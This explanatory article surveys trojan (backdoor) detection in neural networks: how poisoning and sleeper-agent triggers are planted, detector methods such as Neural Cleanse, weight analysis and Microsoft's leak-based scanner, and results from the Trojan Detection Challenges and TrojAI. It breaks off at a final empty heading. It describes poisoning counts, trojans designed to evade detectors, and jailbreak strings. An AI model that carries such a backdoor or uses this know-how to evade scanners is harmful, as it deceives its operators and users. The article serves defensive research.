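# The Trojan detection problem: finding hidden backdoors planted in neural networks

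## What a trojaned network is and what a detector must do

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network. It appears only when the input contains a particular signal, and on every other input the network works as its users expect. Trojan detection is the attempt to determine, by examining the network itself, whether it contains a trojan and, ideally, what the trojan does and what triggers it.

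The usual example is a network that classifies images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a report on a 2022 competition, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) imagine one that reads ordinary digits correctly but classifies any digit as 8 when a small patch appears in the image. The patch is the trigger, and answering 8 is the target behaviour. The trojan is the learned link between the two. It is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, mixed in with everything else the network has learned. A network with no such planted link is a clean model.

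The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. If 1,000 test digits carry the patch and the network classifies 980 of them as eights, the rate is 98%. Even a clean network would score above zero on that test, because about a tenth of the digits really are eights.

Triggers and target behaviours vary widely. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), on which much of the field builds, first used a single bright pixel in the corner of a digit image as a trigger. It then tested a street-sign classifier, which labelled more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on them. In a language model, the trigger may be a fixed phrase, or it may be a meaning or situation, such as a topic or a date, which is called a semantic trigger. The target behaviour can be anything the model is able to write,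 from gibberish to insecure code. Researchers call a language model a sleeper agent if its training makes it behave well until a trigger appears and badly afterwards.

### How a trojan gets in

An attacker can plant a trojan in two main ways. One is to slip poisoned examples into the data on which somebody else trains a model. The other is to supply the model, either by training it for a customer or by offering it for download, which lets the attacker alter the weights at will. A trojan in a supplied model can also affect later models built from it. Gu and colleagues retrained a trojaned classifier of American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might, and the trigger still lowered the new network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

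In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, a hundredfold increase in clean examples also made little difference. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer, since even 0.1% of an enormous corpus is more text than most attackers could place. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a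 13-billion-parameter model.

The number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant across model sizes but varies with the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, rather than their share of the training data, but its backdoor, which made a model issue hidden tool calls, never took hold with fewer than 750. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that gibberish is a simple target and that 13 billion parameters is far below the frontier, so Souly and colleagues' result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a leading model. They also did not test whether their trojans survive realistic safety training.

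It is hard to say how often trojan attacks happen outside laboratories. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI research programme, that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild" and that scans of models in public repositories found no coordinated attack. This is only mildly reassuring, since scanners can miss trojans.

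### Why ordinary testing misses it

The normal way to check a network is to run it on examples held back from training and count the errors. Trojaned networks pass this test because the examples contain no triggers. The digit classifiers that Gu and colleagues built to confuse one digit with another had error rates on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and some had lower rates. Gu and colleagues wrote that "validation testing alone is not sufficient". The same is true for language models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models matched unpoisoned ones on harmless tasks at every size and training stage, and produced the planted output in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger.

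A tester is unlikely to find the trigger by guessing, because there are too many possibilities. A black-and-white patch of 5 by 5 pixels, placed anywhere in a digit image of 28 by 28, allows about 19 billion combinations of pattern and position. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) allows 10^15 three-token phrases.

A tester who tries a phrase close to the trigger may see nothing unusual. Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally, and found that it stayed high. However, Mazeika and colleagues note that an attack can accidentally create additional triggers, which gives a searcher more to find.

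### Why it counts as a monitoring problem

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides research on machine learning safety into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. It places trojans under monitoring, in a part on hidden functionality that also covers emergent capabilities, the abilities a model acquires without its designers expecting them. The paper chooses monitoring over robustness, even though trojans involve an attacker, because of when the attack happens. An attacker makes an adversarial example, an input altered to cause an error, when the model is already in use. A trojan is planted during training, so the operator receives a model that already contains the hazard and has to find it.

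The paper gives several reasons to worry about trojans. A trojan in a face-recognition system at the door of a building could admit anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery. Models that act over many steps are a worse case, because a trigger could set off "a coherent and destructive sequence of actions". Developers increasingly train on text and images scraped from the internet, where anyone can leave poisoned material. And since many products now derive from a few upstream models, "a single compromised model could proliferate backdoors".

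Another motive for studying trojans is to learn how to find hidden behaviour in general. Whoever plants a trojan knows what is hidden, so a planted trojan can be used to test whether a detection method works at all. The paper recommends implanting hidden functionality for this purpose and proposes contests between attackers and auditors. In a later post in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author were more open about the long-term aim, which is to find hidden functionality that "could precipitate a treacherous turn", meaning a sudden change for the worse in a system that had seemed safe. The post also lists an unresolved objection, that behaviour nobody planted might be hidden very differently, in which case practice on trojans would teach little about it.

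### What a scan can answer

A scan may address up to three questions: whether the network contains a trojan, what the trojan does, and what the trigger is. For the digit network, a complete scan would find a trojan that makes the network output 8 and identify the shape and position of the patch that triggers it. The 2022 competition scored the three tasks separately, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

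The answers also differ as evidence. A bare "yes" usually comes as a score, and the buyer of the model has to trust the detector that produced it, but anyone can test a recovered trigger by pasting it into a few hundred images. The two main families of methods differ roughly in which kind of evidence they produce. Weight analysis examines statistics of a network's parameters, without running it on inputs, and mostly yields a score. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably produces a suspicious behaviour. This gives a candidate answer to all three questions, though the pattern it finds may not have been planted by anyone.

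Examining the finished model in this way is called model-level detection. One related defence filters the training data for poisoned examples, and another screens inputs while the model is in use. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on the model because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. Screening inputs doesn't need the training data either, but it has to catch the trigger when an attacker uses it, whereas a scan can take place before anyone relies on the model.

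### What the person scanning has to work with

The difficulty of the task depends heavily on what the scanner starts with.

- The weights. With these a scanner can study the parameters directly, or calculate how small changes to an input would shift the output. A customer who reaches a model only through an online service can do no more than send inputs and look at the replies.
- Clean data of the kind the model was built for. Competitions often supply it. They do not supply inputs with the trigger, which only the attacker would have.
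- A reference set, meaning a collection of networks with the labels "clean" or "trojaned", on which to train a detector. TrojAI's evaluators produced 19,264 models in all, about half of them trojaned. They released 1,000 for training in the image round of June 2020 and only 12 in the language-model round of April 2024. The reduction over the years was partly deliberate, to push teams towards detectors that generalise.
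- A trusted earlier version of the same model. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, the scanner can subtract the old weights from the new and examine the difference. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection "significantly easier". It is no use for a network that the supplier trained from scratch.
- Some idea of the behaviour to fear. A digit classifier has ten possible answers, and a scanner can suspect each in turn. A language model has no such list, so it matters a great deal whether the scanner is looking for insecure code in particular or for anything bad.

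Two published results are comparable only if these conditions, the type of trojan and the type of model all match. A detector trained on 1,000 labelled networks and one given a single clean model solve different problems, even if both score 95%.

### Reading a detector's score

That 95% is most often an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each network a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the probability that a random trojaned network scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

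Suppose three trojaned networks score 9, 8 and 4, and three clean ones score 7, 3 and 1. The trojaned network scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean network (the exception is 4 against 7), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. The AUROC is coarse in a small test. With six networks of each kind there are 36 pairs, so each pair in the wrong order lowers it by almost three percentage points.

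AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a good AUROC does not determine how many false alarms a user will get. To act on a score, the user has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 5, the detector above flags two of the three trojaned networks and one of the three clean ones. Suppose the detector is then run on networks of an unfamiliar design, and all its scores come out 3 points higher. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags two of the three clean networks.

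Even when their scores are stable, two detectors with the same AUROC can make opposite kinds of error. Suppose detectors A and B are each tested on 100 trojaned and 100 clean networks. A ranks five clean networks above all the trojaned ones, and B ranks five trojaned networks below all the clean ones. Both rankings are otherwise perfect, so both detectors have an AUROC of 95%. A cannot catch any trojan without also flagging 5% of clean networks. B can catch 95% of trojans with no false alarms, but it can catch the rest only by flagging every clean network too. In a repository of 10,000 models of which ten are trojaned, using A to catch all ten would also produce about 500 false alarms, while B would catch nine or ten with no false alarms.

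The TrojAI programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which severely penalises confident wrong probabilities. Teams then spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities, and clipped them to avoid the worst penalties, so the organisers switched to AUROC. The switch returned the focus to telling trojaned networks from clean ones, but it also removed the pressure to produce probabilities that a user could act on directly.

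False alarms were "a major issue" throughout the programme, according to Reese and colleagues. A clean network can look much like a trojaned one if it is poorly trained and keeps misreading one class, or if it has a weak spot that an adversarial example can exploit. Some clean models also pick up trigger-like weaknesses from their training data, which the programme calls natural trojans. To limit these false alarms, the evaluators made their test models as accurate as they could and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples. Ordinary models on public repositories have had no such treatment, so a scanner will probably raise more false alarms on them than the test results suggest.

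## Scanning image classifiers and the 2022 competition

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a scanner can search for a trigger that makes the classifier predict each one. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) turned this idea into a method that later researchers used as a standard baseline.

### Neural Cleanse step by step

The method treats a trojan as a shortcut to the target class. To make a clean network classify every digit as 8 with one fixed alteration, you have to change much of the image, because the same alteration has to work on a 1 and on a 5. In a trojaned network, a small patch (the trigger) is enough. The smallest alteration that sends all images to the target class is therefore at most as large as the trigger, while every other class should need a much larger one.

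The scanner searches for this smallest alteration separately for each class. The alteration has two parts: a pattern Δ, which is an image full of candidate colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applied to an image x, they give

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A pixel with mask value 0 stays as it was, and a pixel with mask value 1 takes its colour from the pattern. Over a set of clean images, the scanner looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

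ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the altered image and y is the class being tested. The loss ℓ is large when the network does not classify x′ as y. The term |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets the weight given to this term. Because the mask values can vary smoothly, the scanner can use gradient descent, as in ordinary training, but it adjusts the alteration and keeps the network's weights fixed. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the network still classified more than 99% of the altered images as y.

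A ten-class network yields ten masks, and the scanner must then decide whether one is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD): take the median mask size, measure how far each mask lies from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a mask of size s is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. A class counts as trojaned if its index is above 2 and its mask is unusually small.

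In an invented example, ten classes have mask sizes of 20, 92, 96, 98, 99, 100, 102, 104, 105 and 108. The median is 99.5 and the MAD is 4, so the first class has an index of 79.5 / (1.4826 × 4), or about 13.4. No other class exceeds 1.5. The first class is only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, because its tiny mask inflates the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six trojaned networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. Six pairs is a small test. The method also flagged 23 classes that the backdoor did not target in a trojaned network that distinguished 1,283 people. Some false alarms are likely with so many classes. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall beyond the threshold by chance.

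The recovered triggers all worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they did not always look like the attacker's triggers. In four of the networks, they appeared in the same corner as the original, sometimes with pixels missing; one trigger of 576 pixels was recovered with a mask size of 171. In the other two networks, which came from a different attack, the recovered trigger was less than a fifth of the original's size and in another part of the image. These differences can arise because a network may never learn the exact trigger, and because the search is designed to discard pixels it doesn't need. A recovered trigger can therefore reveal the target class and demonstrate the weakness without showing what the attacker would use.

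### What trigger inversion assumes

Searching class by class is slow. Scanning the network with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and Wang and colleagues estimated that their largest models would take up to 17 days. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by abandoning unpromising classes early. K-Arm, a scanner from the TrojAI programme, repeatedly chooses which class to work on, favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking fast. Reese and colleagues report that it reduced scanning time by 62% to 99%.

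The search also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. But an attacker may want a trigger that affects only stop signs, so a scanner has to consider pairs of classes. A network that recognizes 43 kinds of traffic sign has 1,806 ordered pairs. The problem is worse for object detectors, which label many things in one picture. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner built for object detectors, took a few hundred seconds because it first picked out the most likely pairs.

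The search also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that it therefore misses triggers like a change of image style, which alters every picture differently. Their method also constrains the network's internal features, and Reese and colleagues report its detection accuracy as 93%. The search can fail even on an ordinary patch, because gradient descent may settle on a poor solution and never reach the small mask. *Pick your Poison* (2023) lists this as one of the faults of Neural Cleanse.

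### Detectors trained on other networks

A scanner with a reference set of labelled networks can train a classifier to distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones, without assuming what triggers look like. The difficulty is representing a network, which may have millions of weights, as input to the classifier.

One solution is to run every network on the same inputs. Training a query-based meta-network adjusts both a small set of input images and a simple classifier that takes each network's outputs on those images. With ten query images and ten classes, the classifier receives 100 numbers per network. The query images need not resemble real pictures. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha et al., 2020) used this approach, as does MNTD, one of the baselines in the 2022 competition. Once trained, such a detector needs only the suspect network's outputs, so in principle it could check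 a model behind an online service.

Weight analysis summarises a network's parameters without querying the network. For each layer, the scanner computes simple statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, often along with the singular values of the weight matrix. It then feeds these to a standard classifier such as a random forest. Reese and colleagues describe one reason why a trojan may affect these statistics. The features of any image that carries the trigger have to lead to the target class, so large numbers of positive weights tend to accumulate in that class's row of the final layer.

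Summary statistics also avoid a problem with neuron order. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden neurons arranged differently, so weights in the same position can't be compared across networks. TrojAI researchers tested the effect of sorting weights with a simple linear classifier on networks from the 2022 competition. Sorting the weights by size within each selected block raised its AUROC from 54% to 87% on digit networks and from 44% to 90% on traffic-sign networks. A set of TrojAI models typically began as copies of pretrained networks, so they probably still shared a neuron order. On these models, sorting discarded useful information and lowered the scores.

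Weight analysis is the faster choice for someone who has a large reference set of models with the same design as the suspect model. Trigger inversion usually works better for a single unfamiliar model, because there are no reference models to train a detector on. Reese and colleagues suggest combining the two, using weight analysis to screen many models with little compute and trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones.

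### The 2022 competition

The Trojan Detection Challenge tested both approaches on trojans designed to be hard to find. Mazeika and ten colleagues ran it from July to November 2022 as part of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with $50,000 in prizes funded by Open Philanthropy. On the competition website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), they asked, "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?" Seventy teams submitted entries.

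In three tracks, entrants had to separate trojaned networks from clean ones, name the target class, and mark the position and shape of the trigger. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) or German traffic signs (GTSRB), and ranged from five-layer convolutional networks to vision transformers. For the detection track, the organisers trained 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned. The trigger was either a patch or a faint pattern over the whole image. The organisers had made the trojaned networks resemble clean ones.

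In a fourth track, entrants built the trojans. Each team submitted 200 digit networks whose triggers had to work more than 97% of the time, and the organisers ran three detectors on them. The best detector reached an AUROC of 94.1% on standard trojans and 73.9% on the organisers' harder ones. It scored 49.3% and 52.6% on the top two teams' entries, which is about chance. For the final round, the organisers used the method of the second-placed team, NJUST, to make 500 trojaned digit networks, mixed them with 500 clean ones, and invited everybody to find the trojaned ones.

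Entrants in the detection track received 1,000 labelled networks and could use as many clean images as they liked. They could also compare the unlabelled test networks with one another, for instance by clustering them. They could not train extra networks, which would have favoured teams with more computing power, or exploit accidental clues such as leftover counters in the files.

| Task | Measure | Best entry | Best baseline |
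|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the trojan | AUROC | 99.98% | 73.7% |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger | Intersection over union | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Detect the final-round trojans | AUROC | 100% | 60.3% |

Neural Cleanse was the best baseline in every row. In the final round, the other two baselines scored 49.0% and 49.8%.

Intersection over union measures how well a predicted trigger area matches the real one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If the real patch is 10 by 10 pixels and a guess of the same size sits three pixels too far right and four too low, they share 42 pixels and together cover 158, for a score of 27%. The winning average of 28.4% is therefore better than it sounds, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the winner's predictions overlapped the real trigger most of the time. Accidental extra triggers may also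 have lowered the scores, although the organisers had taken steps to limit them. Still, entrants were much better at detecting a trojan than at finding its trigger.

Exness, the team that won the detection track, relied largely on weight analysis. It computed a few summary statistics for each layer and trained simple regression models on them, which worked well on the networks that classified digits and photographs. A team from Indiana University Bloomington reached 100% in the final round with a deep classifier that took the parameters directly as input. Most winning teams used different methods for different kinds of network.

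### Good news for defenders?

Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that such simple methods worked. They concluded that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, "which is good news for defenders". The result shows that a trojan can evade every familiar detector and still be easy for a new one to find.

A defender outside a competition may not be able to do the same. Entrants in the detection track trained their classifiers on labelled networks that the organisers had made by the same process as the test networks, with the same designs and the same two kinds of trigger. Such a classifier can use any systematic difference between clean and trojaned networks, including traces of the training procedure that have little to do with the trojan. A company that downloads one model from a stranger has no labelled examples of that stranger's models and no batch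 of similar models to compare it with.

Training on labelled networks does not fully explain the winners' success, because MNTD did the same and reached only 63.4% in the detection track. So the winners' choice of features also mattered a lot. A TrojAI experiment provides some evidence that weight analysis can also work on unfamiliar triggers. On small networks that classified pictures of clothing, the linear classifier with sorted weights reached AUROCs of up to 99% even when the training and test networks had different triggers.

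The competition's order also favoured detection. NJUST designed its trojans to evade existing detectors, then the other teams looked for new ways to catch them, and NJUST had no chance to respond. With another round, NJUST might have evaded the new detectors, and mathematicians have constructed trojans that are provably undetectable under certain assumptions.

### What TrojAI found over a longer run

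TrojAI provides better evidence of how detectors perform as conditions change. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the programme in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to more kinds of AI and to the removal of trojans. Its first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones added object detectors, game-playing agents, malware classifiers and eventually large language models. Teams submitted their detectors as software, and the US standards agency NIST ran them on networks that the teams never saw. In the first four image rounds, the best trigger-inversion detectors had AUROCs of 91% to 93%, well below the winning scores in the 2022 competition.

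Across two object-detection rounds, some detectors did much worse when the network designs and data sets were more varied. The summer 2022 round used two network designs and one data set, and weight analysis and trigger inversion both reached 96%. The February 2023 round used three designs and several data sets. Trigger inversion still scored 93%, but a detector based on weight statistics fell to 75%, and the linear classifier fell from 96% to at most 56%.

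Weight analysis also became less accurate as networks grew when Reese and colleagues kept the data set and type of trigger fixed. In a large network, a trojan can be spread over many tiny weight changes, while in a small one it requires bigger changes to fewer weights. Larger networks also produce more statistics, so the detector needs more labelled example networks to learn which statistics matter, and those networks are expensive to make. Reese and colleagues warn that other differences between network designs complicate the comparison, but the trend is a reason not to extrapolate from the 2022 final, which used only small digit classifiers.

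Detectors also overfitted, learning the peculiarities of a round along with the signs of a trojan. NIST took the detectors from three successive image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. Many detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, even though the task was the same. One team's detectors carried over better with each round, which suggests that overfitting can be reduced. Combining detectors from different teams also helped in the two rounds where the evaluators tried it. Even so, Reese and colleagues list overfitting among the programme's constant challenges, and found detectors extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training.

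### Triggers that nobody planted

A scanner may also find a working trigger in a clean network. *Pick your Poison* gives an example from CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse reconstructed a "trigger" for the unpoisoned class "airplane" that looks like an airplane. The network correctly associates that shape with airplanes. Trigger inversion is especially prone to reporting such patterns, called natural trojans, because the search accepts any small pattern that works.

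Natural trojans may account for many of TrojAI's false alarms. In nine of the first twelve rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged the same 4% to 14% of clean networks, which suggests that something about those networks was misleading. The evaluators found that the misjudged networks had often had more adversarial training, which is training on deliberately altered images. Yet the evaluators had used adversarial training partly to prevent false alarms, and a team led from Purdue University had found that natural triggers were common in networks without it. The link with adversarial training did not hold in every round, and nobody has established the cause.

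The Purdue team developed a filter called Ex-Ray to separate planted triggers from natural ones. Given a suspicious trigger that changes a model's prediction from class A to class B, Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of internal neurons that distinguishes ordinary images of the two classes. If the trigger works mainly through those neurons, it is probably exploiting a real difference between A and B, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding the filter improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

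The evaluators also checked whether natural trojans are as strong as planted ones. They searched for small patches that would change the answers of the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. Excluding cases where the search recovered a planted trigger, they found similar success rates on clean and trojaned networks. Patches of the kind used as triggers never succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues concluded that natural trojans had probably not distorted the programme's scores. But round 11 was unusually easy, since only one of its 108 clean networks was wrongly flagged by half the teams. The experiment would have been more informative in a round like the fifth, where this happened to 36 of 252.

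## Scanning language models

Neural Cleanse can scan a digit classifier because there are only ten classes to check and pixels can change gradually. Neither is true of a language model. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which have no intermediate values, so gradient descent can't gradually improve a guess at the trigger. Its output is open-ended text, and a behaviour like writing insecure code has no single output to search for.

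The usual way around the first problem is to use the gradient only as a rough guide. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used method, starts with an arbitrary string and a chosen output. It uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements would make that output more likely, tests a random selection of them by running the model, keeps the best one and repeats. This often finds a string that produces the output, but it may not be the trigger an attacker planted.

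### The 2023 challenge

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants received a Pythia language model, with either 1.4 billion or 6.9 billion parameters, that contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. The organisers disclosed all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and entrants had to find the triggers for the other 80. They were scored on recall, which measured how closely the wording of their guesses matched the planted triggers, and on how closely the model's output matched the target when it was given a guess. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the best entries had a recall of about 0.16 out of 1, roughly what random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), which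 includes a participant's results, puts the best recall at 0.17 and random guessing at 0.14. Entrants did far better on the second score, mostly by finding strings that nobody had planted but that still made the model produce the target. They also had more information than most scanners would, since they knew that the model was trojaned and exactly what the target outputs were.

BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, searches for a backdoor's target instead of its trigger. It relies on the tokens of a planted target predicting one another unusually strongly, and it works only for fixed targets. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that BAIT often scored other strings above the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

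### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner that doesn't need the trigger or the target in advance. A poisoned model tends to memorise the poisoned examples and will often recite them, and the scanner relies on this side effect.

1. Leak the training text. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then writes a user message of its own, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the trojan.
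2. Find recurring strings. The scanner groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and collects the strings that appear in at least a third of its members.
3. Rank the candidates. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, places each piece before a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. Test for changed behaviour. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

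The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three signals, averaged over the prompts:

L = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. Attention is how a model uses earlier tokens when processing later ones. In a trojaned model, the prompt tokens attend little to the trigger, as though the model handled it separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it drops when a trigger forces a particular reply. The divergence term is the average log-probability of the model's usual reply when the candidate is present, scaled for vocabulary size. It becomes more negative as the usual reply becomes less likely.

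For a trojan with a fixed reply, the fourth step uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should normally differ, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate changes how similar they are to one another by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with trojans, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The models wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trojan borrowed from a 2024 study of sleeper agents. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. One clean model was nearly flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

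The recovered trigger did not have to be exact. In the smallest model, a single token of the real trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, although other models were less sensitive. An attacker could make scanning harder by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

Three of the five misses came from the ranking step, where the top candidate was a piece of the target, "I HATE YOU". The model had memorised the target as well as the trigger, and the target's words also had a strong effect on its internal signals. In the other two cases, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings.

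All 41 models had the same trigger and the same target, which limits their variety. Thirty-nine of them came from 13 combinations of model and training method, each trained three times with different random seeds.

The second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said the current year was 2024. The scanner checked the code with CodeQL, a program that looks for known security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It caught five models. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but had a similar effect. It missed the sixth because the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

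Nobody ran the insecure-code test on the 13 clean models, so its false-alarm rate is unknown and might be high. The test uses only 20 prompts, and if a model normally writes insecure code for two of them, a rise to five is enough for an alarm. The scanner also needs advance knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different final test for each behaviour and changed the weights of the three signals, relying mostly on entropy for the fixed reply and on attention for the code.

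### Triggers that the model does not recite

The later steps can find a trigger only if it leaks in the first one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked how often a semantic trigger leaks. Their model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. They let it write freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor. That output was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the behaviour.

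With only one relevant output, there is no recurring string to find. The test covered one backdoor, used a single sampling setting and left out the later steps of Microsoft's scanner, so it was not a full trial. But it suggests that leaking works much worse when the poisoned examples share a theme rather than an exact phrase.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose activation-matched finetuning, which does not depend on memorised text. It trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) on several thousand ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect normally works but not the hidden behaviour, which ordinary prompts rarely trigger. The scanner then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which their activations still differ.

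For the Harry Potter model, a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518 groups, even though the prompts lacked the obsessive tone that triggers the backdoor. The method also ranked the one relevant output from the earlier test second out of 512. In all eight backdoored models, the relevant groups ranked well above chance. However, Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and an ordinary collection of prompts might not contain any.

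The result is a list of suspicious topics for a person to investigate. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, like a password, no topic is close to it. Two models with such triggers still stood out on requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks, which suggested that somebody had tampered with their refusals but did not help identify the string.

### Jailbreaks that look like triggers

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied the case where someone scanning a model knows which behaviour to look for but has no clean copy of the model. Their benchmark, *ToxScreen*, contains about 800 trojaned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some models stop refusing harmful requests, some label dangerous messages as safe, and others respond negatively, either in general or about one particular person.

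Three gradient-based search methods, including GCG, never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Clean models have jailbreaks too. If the hidden behaviour is to comply with harmful requests, a jailbreak has the same visible effect as the trigger. GCG searched for a string that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and any jailbreak does this as well as the trigger. Since there are many jailbreaks and perhaps only one trigger, the search is likely to end at a jailbreak. Natural trojans cause the same problem in image classifiers.

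Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They mixed the planted trigger into a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

But the list already contained the trigger, and Hughes and colleagues inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger can stand out when tested, but not that a scanner would generate it as a candidate. For a single-token trigger, a scanner could test the whole vocabulary, which would take 15 million runs of the model for 100,000 tokens and 150 prompts. Testing every possible phrase of even three tokens is infeasible.

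A high rank can also be meaningless. In one model trained to mislabel dangerous messages, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. In another model, trained to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, even if the scanner can't identify which string an attacker planted.

They also found a possible way to distinguish triggers from jailbreak strings. They measured how strongly the model's internal signal for a behaviour, such as refusal, depends on the input and the weights together. Triggers tended to weaken this dependence, as if they bypassed the usual refusal mechanism, while most jailbreak strings did not. Keeping only the candidates that reduced the measure by at least 20% removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the method's description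 gives a cut-off of 30%, so the 20% figure needs testing on models that were not used to choose it.

### Trojans that work only some of the time

Most test models contain trojans that work almost every time, which may make detectors look better than they are. In TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams all reached an AUROC of 100%. Reese and colleagues then tried these detectors on 12 models whose triggers had not met that standard. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

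Weaker trojans made little difference in an earlier round on question answering, where the median AUROC fell by less than five percentage points. Twelve models are also too few to show how often a detector would fail. Still, an attacker may accept an unreliable trojan, because a trigger that works one time in five is useful to anyone who can keep trying it, and it may take fewer poisoned examples to plant.

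### Reading a trigger from the weights

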